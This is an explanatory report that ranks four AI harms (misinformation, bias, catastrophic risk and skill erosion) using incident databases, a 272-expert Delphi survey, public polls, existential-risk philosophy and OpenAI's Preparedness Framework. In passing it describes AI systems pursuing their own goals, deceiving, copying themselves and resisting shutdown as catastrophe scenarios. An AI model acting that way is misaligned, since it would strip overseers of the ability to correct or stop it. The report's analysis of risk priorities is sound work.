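# Ranking AI harms: misinformation, bias, catastrophic risk and skill erosion

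## What the four harms are and what it means to rank them

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which harms deserve attention first. Four come up repeatedly: misinformation, bias, catastrophic risk and skill erosion. Governments, charities and AI companies have limited money and staff for reducing these harms, so every grant and regulation reflects some order of priority, even if nobody has written it down. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and partly about values. Much of it also comes from people meaning different things by "ranking".

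### The four harms

Misinformation is false or misleading content that AI produces or spreads, by accident or on purpose. The deliberate kind is called disinformation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who cited six cases in a court brief without noticing that a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, had made them up.

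An AI system is biased when it treats some groups of people worse than others or works less well for them. Suppose an employer trains a résumé-scoring program on records of its past hires, who were nearly all men. The program learns to mark down applications that mention a women's college, and qualified women never reach an interview, though nobody intended it. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public archive of reported AI harms, included job-applicant scoring among the cases it added between May and July 2026.

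Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, up to human extinction. For example, a small group could use an AI model to design a pathogen and choose where to release it, killing more than a million people. Nothing of the kind has happened, but there are precursors. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) cites a small pharmaceutical company whose generative AI produced designs for 40,000 nerve agents in less than six hours. A catastrophe might also happen without a human attacker, if a very capable AI system pursued goals of its own and people could not shut it down.

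Skill erosion covers both deskilling and never-skilling. Deskilling is when a person loses a skill they once had because an AI now does the task. For example, a study of endoscopists in Poland reported that doctors who had worked for months with an AI that highlights growths during colonoscopies found fewer growths once the AI was off. Never-skilling is when a beginner doesn't acquire a skill because an AI did the practice tasks. A trainee who has had the AI since the first day may be worse at the job than the deskilled doctor, but a before-and-after test would show no loss because the trainee never had the skill. To detect never-skilling, researchers need a comparison group that learned without the AI.

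Overreliance, which means depending on or trusting an AI system more than its reliability warrants, is a cause of skill erosion, but either can occur without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behavior in a particular instance, such as accepting a wrong answer or handing over a decision one should have kept. The lawyers with the invented cases overrelied, but they presumably still knew how to look up a case. People who use calculators lose speed at mental arithmetic without overrelying, since the answers they get are correct. Ibrahim and colleagues allow that such narrow deskilling may matter little, because the tool is dependable and the skill is self-contained. They worry more about broad deskilling in reasoning, writing and judgment, where language models still make mistakes and people need those same abilities to catch them.

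The four harms also differ in how far along they are. Bias and misinformation are happening now. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* draws on 1,600 incidents reported to the AI Incident Database. Discrimination and toxic content make up one of the three most common groups of incidents, and systems that generate video, voice or images account for around half of recent reports. Much of this synthetic media is used for fraud rather than political misinformation.

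Catastrophic harm from AI is mostly a future risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that in the years up to 2025, most incidents involving malicious actors were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and few were cyberattacks. Nearly all the incidents classed as AI safety failures involved systems that did their job badly, rather than systems with dangerous abilities or goals of their own.

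Skill erosion is occurring, but slowly, and it rarely produces an incident. A report needs a date and an event, but a doctor can gradually get worse at spotting growths without either. Reporting is also voluntary, so the archive reflects only what someone noticed and chose to report. The lack of reports about skill erosion is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

### Three questions that "ranking" can mean

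A house with a leaky roof and old wiring illustrates the terms. It is June, and no rain will fall until October. If nobody mends the roof, the leak is certain to ruin $6,000 of ceilings over the winter. A fire would destroy the house, a $400,000 loss, but the chance of one in the next year is 1 in 1,000.

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, and the fire ranks first by severity. Expected harm is severity multiplied by probability, summed over the possible outcomes. The leak's expected harm is $6,000 and the fire's is $400, so the leak ranks first on this measure, by a factor of fifteen. But if the fire would also kill the person asleep upstairs, and the owner values that life at $10 million, the fire's expected harm becomes 0.001 × $10.4 million, or $10,400, and it overtakes the leak. The ranking changes because the second calculation includes a loss that the first left out, while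 the probability of a fire stays the same.

Counting only property losses, a $20 smoke alarm would halve the expected fire damage, and a $3,000 roof repair would prevent all the damage to the ceilings. Urgency is how much is lost by acting later instead of now. In June, putting off the roof repair until September loses nothing, because it will not rain before then. Putting off the alarm until September loses about $50, which is half the expected fire damage over those three months. The fire is therefore more urgent even though the leak is the larger expected harm, which shows that a harm can be important without being urgent.

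Tractability is how much of a harm a given amount of effort would remove. Each dollar spent on a first alarm prevents $10 of expected damage in the first year, compared with $2 for each dollar spent on the roof. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into reducing a harm. It matters because people tend to take the cheap, effective measures early. In a house that already has five alarms, a sixth would prevent almost no damage, so the next dollar is better spent on the roof.

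Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost a harm can be undone. A plasterer can replace a ceiling in a week and a house can be rebuilt in a year, but nobody can bring back a person who died in it. Low reversibility makes a harm more severe because the damage lasts. It can also make the harm more urgent, because any protection has to be in place before the harm occurs.

"Which harm should come first?" can mean which harm is largest, which needs action soonest, or where the next unit of effort would do the most good. Let H(e) be the expected harm that remains when society puts an amount of effort e into reducing it. The size of a harm is H at today's level of effort. Its urgency is the extra harm that results from starting later instead of now. The value of the next unit of effort is H(e) − H(e + 1), which can be tiny even for an enormous harm if nobody knows how to reduce it.

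A funder or regulator needs to know where additional effort would reduce harm most. A foundation with a million dollars left this year is choosing between two sets of projects, each of which will reduce one of these harms slightly. Organizations commonly spend on each risk in proportion to its expected harm, as the international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). This works tolerably when effort is about equally effective against every risk, and badly when it isn't. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts but did not ask how tractable each risk is, so their results indicate how large the risks are but not where additional effort would help most.

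When the questions are kept separate, an answer to one doesn't settle the others. "Skill erosion is less urgent than the other three" is a claim about timing. Someone can accept it and still think that skill erosion will turn out to be a very large harm, or that a small grant would do an unusual amount of good there because so few people work on it. Similarly, an argument that catastrophe would be the worst of the four establishes its severity, but deciding where to send money takes further argument.

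None of these quantities is easy to measure for AI, even for harms that have already happened. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten past incidents and rated the severity of ten types of damage, such as physical harm or financial loss. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, a level statisticians conventionally call "fair". The test was small and the reports were incomplete, but the reviewers at least had reports of real events, which don't exist for a catastrophe.

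Neglectedness is at least partly measurable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort a large collection of AI governance documents by the risks they cover. Security flaws in AI systems were among the best-covered risks. Concentration of power was among the least covered, although the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed ranked it among the five most severe. A document can mention a risk without addressing it, so coverage is a crude gauge of effort, but it does show that risks experts consider severe can get little attention.

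### Where the four harms sit in the MIT AI Risk Repository

Several surveys and incident counts use the list of risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. To build it, Slattery and colleagues searched for existing lists and classifications of AI risks, kept 74 documents and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They sorted 1,506 of these into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The domains contain 24 subdomains. A second scheme classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system goes into use. Slattery and colleagues present the repository as a catalog, not a ranking, and it contains no estimates of how likely or severe any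 risk is.

None of the four harms corresponds to a single entry.

| Harm | Main subdomains | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 3.1, 3.2, 4.1 | False information that AI gives out inadvertently; a polluted information ecosystem and the loss of a shared reality; deliberate disinformation, together with surveillance |
| Bias | 1.1, 1.3 | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; unequal performance across groups |
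| Catastrophic risk | 4.2, 7.1, 7.2 | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; AI pursuing its own goals against human ones; AI with dangerous capabilities |
| Skill erosion | 5.1, 5.2 | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |

(The numbers follow the paper. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the live version of the list, has cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3 and fraud as 4.2.)

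The parts of a single harm can have different causes. In an earlier edition, which covered 65 documents, Slattery and colleagues traced 90% of the risks under 3.1 to a decision or action by an AI system, and 70% of those under 4.1 to humans. Catastrophic risk is similarly divided, with 76% of the entries in 4.2 traced to humans and 72% of those in 7.1 to AI systems. These results depend on how the source documents phrased each risk, so a sentence beginning "the model generates" tended to be attributed to the AI. Even so, training models better might greatly reduce the risks under 3.1 but do much less to stop a government from running a propaganda campaign.

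Of the four harms, skill erosion fits the definitions worst. The definition of 5.1 is mostly about misplaced trust and emotional dependence. That of 5.2 is about handing over decisions, and mentions mental abilities only at the end, with people "becoming cognitively enfeebled". Neither mentions a trainee who never learns the job. An expert who gives 5.1 a low score may have been thinking about people who confide in chatbots, in which case the score is little evidence of how the expert would rate the harm to a doctor who has to work with the AI off.

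The way a list divides harms into categories can change their ranking even when the facts and everyone's opinions stay the same. Suppose 100 experts each name their top concern, and 40 choose misinformation, 35 catastrophe and 25 bias. Misinformation ranks first. If the ballot instead lists misinformation's three subdomains, and its 40 votes split 15, 13 and 12, catastrophe ranks first with 35. If catastrophe is also split into its three subdomains, with 14, 12 and 9 votes, bias moves from last to first with the same 25 votes.

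Something similar happens in the repository itself. Across the 65 documents of the earlier edition, the socioeconomic and AI safety failure domains came up most often, and misinformation and human-computer interaction came up least. The two most frequent domains have six subdomains each, while the two least frequent have two each, so the frequent ones had more chances to be mentioned. Disinformation appeared in more than half of the documents, but it counts toward the domain of malicious actors. If it were counted under misinformation, that domain would probably rank higher.

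Average ratings have a different weakness. Merging a grave risk with a mild one lowers the average, and experts rating a broad category may each picture a different part of it. Saeri and colleagues concede that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programs for autonomous weapons and lone actors misusing off-the-shelf tools. Expected harm holds up better because dividing misinformation into smaller categories doesn't change the total, provided the categories don't overlap. Categories in the repository sometimes do overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both 4.2 and 7.2, so adding the two to estimate catastrophic harm would count the same deaths twice.

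## How experts and the public rank AI harms

Most surveys about AI risk treat AI as a single danger, so they can't show which harms people would put first. But in a study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, experts rated 24 separate AI risks on one scale. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own over several rounds. Overreliance, one of the two entries closest to skill erosion, ranked 20th by severity. Yet worried Americans most often mention damage to human abilities and relationships when pollsters ask them to explain their concern in their own words. Much of this disagreement arises because the experts and the public were asked different questions.

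### How the Delphi study worked

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, including 102 who worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at the companies that build the most capable AI models. To qualify, panelists needed either at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. False information had 71 raters and overreliance had 111.

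The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the panelists saw charts of the group's answers along with other experts' comments, and could change their own ratings. 214 people completed all three rounds.

For each risk, panelists divided 100 points among five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to September 2030. The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm, four of which appear here.

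| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
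| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

The other six are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, human and civil rights, and privacy.

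The panelists did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organizations add no new safeguards aimed at AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so panelists may have pictured different policies.

A risk's mean severity is the average of the severity levels' numbers, weighted by each level's share of the points. For example, one panelist who studies AI fairness gave unfair discrimination 70 points at "substantial" (level 3) and 30 at "severe" (level 4), for a mean of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3.

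### What the severity ranking shows

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
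| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

(The last figure for false information comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press article that gets the panel's top concerns wrong, so it is less certain than the others.)

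"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes study co-author Peter Slattery calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks." The top five therefore overlap. If a race led a company to release a model that then helped someone build a weapon, the same deaths could count under three headings.

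The order of the top five risks means very little. Their mean scores span 0.05 points, while switching to the mitigations scenario lowered the typical risk's mean score by 0.44. The chances of catastrophe are further apart. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly, but the gap of nearly nine percentage points between the two estimates is larger than sampling chance would usually produce.

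The two measures can differ so much because the mean treats every step on the scale as the same size, while in deaths the step from "substantial" to "severe" can be a factor of ten thousand. The fairness researcher's ratings gave a mean of 3.3, close to the top of the table, with no points on catastrophe. Because a small chance of an enormous loss can dominate expected harm, mean severity is a poor proxy for it. If only catastrophes mattered and all were equally large, dangerous capabilities would carry about 1.7 times the expected harm of false information, although their mean scores differ by less than 2%.

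The order changes when the risks are ranked by their chance of catastrophe instead of their mean severity. AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, isn't in the top five by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe was rated at about 17%, slightly above that of competitive dynamics. Environmental harm, at 17% according to PPC Land, and governance failure, at about 14%, also rank above false information, which drops from fifth to eighth at best. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, sorts by chance of catastrophe unless the user switches to the mean.

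"Catastrophe", the top level of the scale, also covers events as different as human extinction and a $100 billion loss. At $10 million per life, the value the homeowner used in the earlier example, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, but the scale's threshold for deaths is one million. A harm that mostly costs money can therefore reach the top level much more easily than one that mostly kills people. One panelist noted that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore not the panel's estimate of the chance of a million deaths, and the study doesn't provide one.

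Panelists also disagreed about what to compare the harm with. One cited a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance wouldn't cover, it is unclear how many of those deaths the formula caused. A panelist who counts all of them will rate bias as more severe than one who counts only the deaths a realistic alternative would have prevented.

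The percentages may all be too high. People worried about AI are more likely to join a panel on AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35% or less, though that figure covers only events that kill at least 800 million people. If everyone overestimated by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. But the raters mostly differed from risk to risk, and those who study weapons may be more alarmed about weapons than those who study bias are about bias. In the severity ratings, panelists disagreed most about how many points to give catastrophe, and three rounds of feedback didn't resolve the disagreement.

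In the mitigations scenario, the panel's estimated chance of catastrophe fell by a little under half for both dangerous capabilities and false information. Among the five risks in the table, only competitive dynamics stands out, with a fall of nearly 60%. In percentage points, the chance fell most for the risks that started highest, by 10 points for dangerous capabilities against about 6 for false information. These figures give little reason to think that cost-effective measures work much better against catastrophic capabilities than against misinformation. They are weak evidence, though, since the panel wasn't asked directly how easy each risk is to reduce.

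### Why overreliance ranked 20th and 8th

After rating the risks they knew about, all the panelists saw the full list of 24 and chose up to three that most concerned them for the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of panelists, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Overreliance came eighth. Opinion was spread widely, since random choices would have given each risk up to 12.5% and even the top risk got only about twice that.

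The severity scale explains at least part of the difference between eighth and 20th. Bias has its own column, "differential treatment". Misinformation appears in the columns for democratic norms and toxic content, where the worst outcome includes a worldwide inability to tell what is true. None of the ten columns covers skill, thinking or mental health. A panelist who believed that AI would make millions of people worse at reasoning could record that harm only by estimating the deaths, financial losses or rights violations it would cause.

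Saeri and colleagues also had no column covering harm to AI systems themselves. Panelists found that risk hard to score, so the researchers left it out of their main charts and warned against reading its low rating as a sign that it is unimportant. The problem is milder for skill erosion, because a doctor who has lost a skill can cause deaths, which the scale does count. Still, the study's ranking of overreliance deserves some of the same caution, because the researchers say that gradual social and economic changes may be harder to picture on the scale than security threats.

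The five-year horizon probably lowers overreliance's ranking too. A medical student who began leaning on AI in 2025 may still be a supervised trainee in 2030, so most of the harm from anything she failed to learn would come after the period the study covers. But the horizon can't explain why overreliance ranked higher on one question than on the other, since both covered the same years.

Another possible explanation is that different people answered the two questions. The 111 panelists who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity, but all 272 could name it as a top concern. People may worry about overreliance because they see it in their own work, while those who study it may have good reasons to think it less severe than it seems to others. Comparing how often the specialists and the other panelists named it would test this. If the specialists named it at least as often, lack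 of expertise wouldn't explain its higher rank among top concerns, and the limits of the scale would be the more likely explanation.

The panelists' comments confirm that their ratings for overreliance and loss of human agency, the two entries closest to skill erosion, covered much more than skill. On overreliance, one panelist pointed to court briefs with invented cases, which could easily cost $10,000 each. Another described judgment gradually eroding in healthcare, education and government, which would be "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized." On loss of human agency, one panelist put 10 points on "severe" because people who use chatbots as therapists might take their own lives. Another put 10 points on "catastrophic", partly because people might gradually lose their influence over society.

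The panel ranked overreliance near the bottom, but even with mitigations it gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Taken at face value, that is at least a 5% chance that overreliance and unsafe use of AI will kill a million people, cause $100 billion in losses, or do comparable damage. This estimate is more alarming than most arguments for taking skill erosion seriously, and it may reflect how freely the panel used the top of the scale more than the danger of overreliance.

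### What the American public says

Pew Research Center polls come closest to ranking these harms. In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 US adults, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports the main reasons this group gave in their own words. The most common, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Next came harm to accurate information (18%), doubts about whether people can control AI (17%), and crime and other malicious uses (11%).

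Press reports that put skills first and misinformation second are accurate, but skills may lead only because the top category combines two worries, losing abilities and losing relationships. If the 27% split evenly between them, each would have about 13%, and misinformation would come first. The worry about control also differs from a fear of catastrophe. The man Pew Research Center quotes to illustrate it was concerned that society would be too slow to regulate AI.

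An open question like this one records only one main reason per person, usually the first that comes to mind. Since 27% of 57% is about 15%, roughly one American adult in seven volunteered the erosion of abilities and connections. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports far more agreement with a closed question in the same survey, in which 53% said that AI will make people worse at thinking creatively. Many people evidently hold this view even though it isn't their main reason for worry.

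Job loss shows the difference even more clearly. It wasn't among the four reasons Pew singled out in 2025, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, found that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The 71% is higher than the 27% mainly because one question suggested the answer and the other didn't, so comparing them doesn't show that jobs are the bigger worry. The same survey found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 31% to 55%. These figures show that worry is growing but not which harm is behind it.

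Polls tend to find the most concern when they ask about a single harm, because people can worry about several harms at once. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The wording makes it easy to agree, since someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it is possible. The poll also followed widely reported warnings about AI agents acting on their own. The poll doesn't show that the public would rank extinction above misinformation, because respondents didn't have to choose between them.

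When a Quinnipiac University poll asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents that cause harm on their own. This is a ranking, but only of two catastrophic risks. A poll that made people choose among misinformation, bias, catastrophe and skill erosion would show much more about their priorities than another question about how worried they are.

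The subjects a pollster chooses also affect which harm looks largest. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey about AI's effects on human connection, purpose and thinking. In the survey, 55% of adults weren't confident that people will keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were. Among chatbot users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. These results show that many people worry about losing skills and some believe they already are. But the survey's main topics didn't include bias or catastrophe, so it can't show how concern about skills compares with concern about either. Feeling dependent is also different from having lost a skill, and most people in the survey were generally positive about their use of AI. Some said chatbots had taught them new things.

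### Where the rankings agree and clash

| Harm | Delphi panel, by mean severity | Delphi panel, top three concerns | Americans who rate AI's risks high, main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | False information 5th | Disinformation 3rd, loss of consensus reality joint 4th | Harm to accurate information 2nd |
| Bias | Outside the top 5 | Outside the top 5 | Not among the 4 reasons Pew describes |
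| Catastrophic risk | Dangerous capabilities and weapons joint 1st | Weapons and cyberattacks 1st | Lack of control over AI 3rd |
| Skill erosion | Overreliance 20th | Overreliance 8th | Erosion of abilities and connections 1st |

Misinformation and catastrophic risk are both near the top of all three lists, but experts and the public appear to focus on different parts of the misinformation problem. The panel ranked false information that AI spreads by accident fifth by severity, while its top concerns were deliberate campaigns and the loss of a shared reality. Many Americans in Pew's survey worried about being unable to tell what is real from what AI has made, which is closer to the panel's top concerns than to the harm it ranked fifth.

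Bias is not near the top of any of these rankings. One likely reason is that it mostly harms particular groups. If an AI system shuts a tenth of the population out of good jobs, the other nine-tenths may never notice, so bias will rank low in a poll of people's main worries even if the harm to that tenth is very large. The expert ranking can also understate harm to particular groups, because only global oppression qualifies for the top level of its scale.

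The public's and the panel's views on catastrophe are closer than they appear in the table. Both rank deliberate misuse above AI systems that act on their own. The panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment about 17%, while 52% of Americans were more concerned about misuse and 33% about AI acting on its own. Catastrophe comes to mind more readily for experts on AI risk, who think about it as part of their work, than for most Americans, who express concern about human survival only when a pollster raises it.

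Experts and the public disagree most about skill erosion, though neither side is clearly wrong. The panel estimated how much death, financial loss and damage to rights and institutions overreliance would cause by 2030. The Americans Pew surveyed gave their main reason for thinking AI is risky, without a scale or a time frame. Someone could consistently believe that losing the habit of thinking for oneself is the worst harm AI will do to most people, and that this loss will cause very few deaths in the next five years.

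None of these surveys measured urgency. The title of Burnham's article calls the panel's top five risks the "most urgent", but the panelists rated severity, not how much would be lost by acting later. One panelist did expect loss of human agency to be "highly neglected over the next 5 years" and thought those years might offer all the leverage for preventing the worst outcomes. The panelist's example, a society that relies on AI agents too heavily to switch them off, is much more extreme than a student never learning to write an essay, but the same reasoning would apply to skill erosion if lost skills turn out to be hard to rebuild.

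## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

People who put catastrophic risk first argue mainly from the size and permanence of the loss. They can accept that misinformation and bias do far more damage today, and that an AI catastrophe will probably never happen. Their argument has four premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI could destroy vastly more than misinformation, bias or skill erosion.
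2. Nobody could undo it.
3. Safeguards have to exist beforehand, because people can't wait for the first catastrophe and learn from it.
4. The probability of a catastrophe is not negligible.

Proponents argue that preventing an AI catastrophe should come before reducing the other harms because the loss would be vast, permanent and reasonably likely. The argument also needs the premise that effort now would make a catastrophe noticeably less likely. If astronomers found a 1% chance that an unstoppable asteroid would hit the Earth, the loss would meet all three conditions, but money spent on deflecting the asteroid would be wasted.

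The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. His examples included machine intelligence and advanced biotechnology. He proposed that people who want to help humanity as a whole follow a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He didn't treat the rule as absolute, since people have other moral goals, but he thought it would keep them from putting limited altruism into projects that achieve much less.

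In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that existential risks call for prevention because "learning from failure becomes impossible by definition." They distinguish these risks from catastrophes that affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery. Europe, for example, recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its population. The premise that the harm can't be undone is therefore strongest for extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If an engineered pathogen killed two million people, nothing would bring them back, but the survivors could still improve their defenses against the next one.

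### Future generations or only people alive now

In his version of the argument, Bostrom counts people who don't exist yet. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

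Bostrom then estimated how many people might live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be 10^16 (ten million billion) more lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. His estimates that include space settlement and digital minds are far larger.

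These sums assume that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. Someone who thinks that nobody is wronged by never being born can reject Bostrom's figure and still put catastrophe first. The version that counts only people alive now needs one line:

1% chance × 8 billion people = 80 million expected deaths

That is roughly the death toll of the Second World War. It would be hard for bias or misinformation to cause as many deaths, even if both got much worse.

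The two versions lead to different priorities within catastrophic risk. If only the living count, an 8% chance of killing a billion people is as bad as a 1% chance of killing everyone, but on Bostrom's figures extinction is vastly worse. A catastrophe in 2095 would mostly kill people who haven't been born yet, so anyone who counts only the living has to believe the danger will arrive fairly soon to put catastrophic risk first.

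The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the larger figure in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Bostrom assumes that humanity will last a billion years if it survives the present danger, so removing a 20% risk of extinction would gain two million centuries. Suppose instead that every century carries a 20% risk, and that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount. The expected future is then worth four centuries (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on), and removing this century's risk entirely raises it to five, a gain of one century. If the risk is 1% per century, removing this century's share raises the expected future from 99 centuries to 100, also a gain of one.

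The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, often called the "time of perils". If the risk is 20% this century and then falls permanently to one in a million per century, removing this century's risk adds about 200,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds to expect such a steep and lasting fall. His objection seriously weakens the claim that tiny reductions in risk are worth more than almost anything else, a claim many people already distrust. It doesn't affect the estimate of 80 million expected deaths, which doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries.

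### How OpenAI turns the argument into a filter

AI companies can't prepare for every possible harm before they release a model, so they need some way of deciding which to prepare for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five tests that a risk must pass:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the AI's abilities to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the model can track how close it is to making the harm possible.
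- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people couldn't have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the severe harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

Three areas pass OpenAI's tests and become "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a revision of the framework in August 2026, so these tests may change.

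OpenAI doesn't run bias or skill erosion through the tests, but its wording is clear enough to apply to all four harms.

| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Disputed |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Catastrophic risk: engineered pathogens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
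| Catastrophic risk: AI that copies itself and resists shutdown | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skill erosion | Yes | Not before release | Possibly | Partly | Depends on whether skills return |

Bias is the easiest of the four harms to measure, since a company can compare how a résumé-scoring program treats men and women. Employers could already buy biased scoring programs in 2021, and they can retrain a program once they find the fault. Bias harms a rejected applicant at once, but it would cause thousands of deaths only through many wrong decisions over several years, probably in medicine.

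No test of a model before release can show how much skill erosion it will cause, such as what a doctor will have forgotten after a year of using it. Whether the harm is irremediable depends on whether lost skills come back with practice.

OpenAI also leaves some catastrophic risks out of its higher tier. It judged that its account of how an AI might replicate itself and resist shutdown wasn't mature enough, so it put this danger in a lower tier called "Research Categories". Nuclear weapons are in the same tier, partly because OpenAI can't study them fully without classified information. The severity of a nuclear attack is not in doubt, but severity alone doesn't qualify a risk for the higher tier.

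The five tests therefore pick out harms that need safeguards before a model's release and that a company can test for, rather than ranking harms by size. A harm can fail them because it builds up slowly, even if it eventually becomes enormous. OpenAI notes that it handles many less severe risks by other means.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the "Critical" level if it could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and don't meet its criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company does instead, including limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

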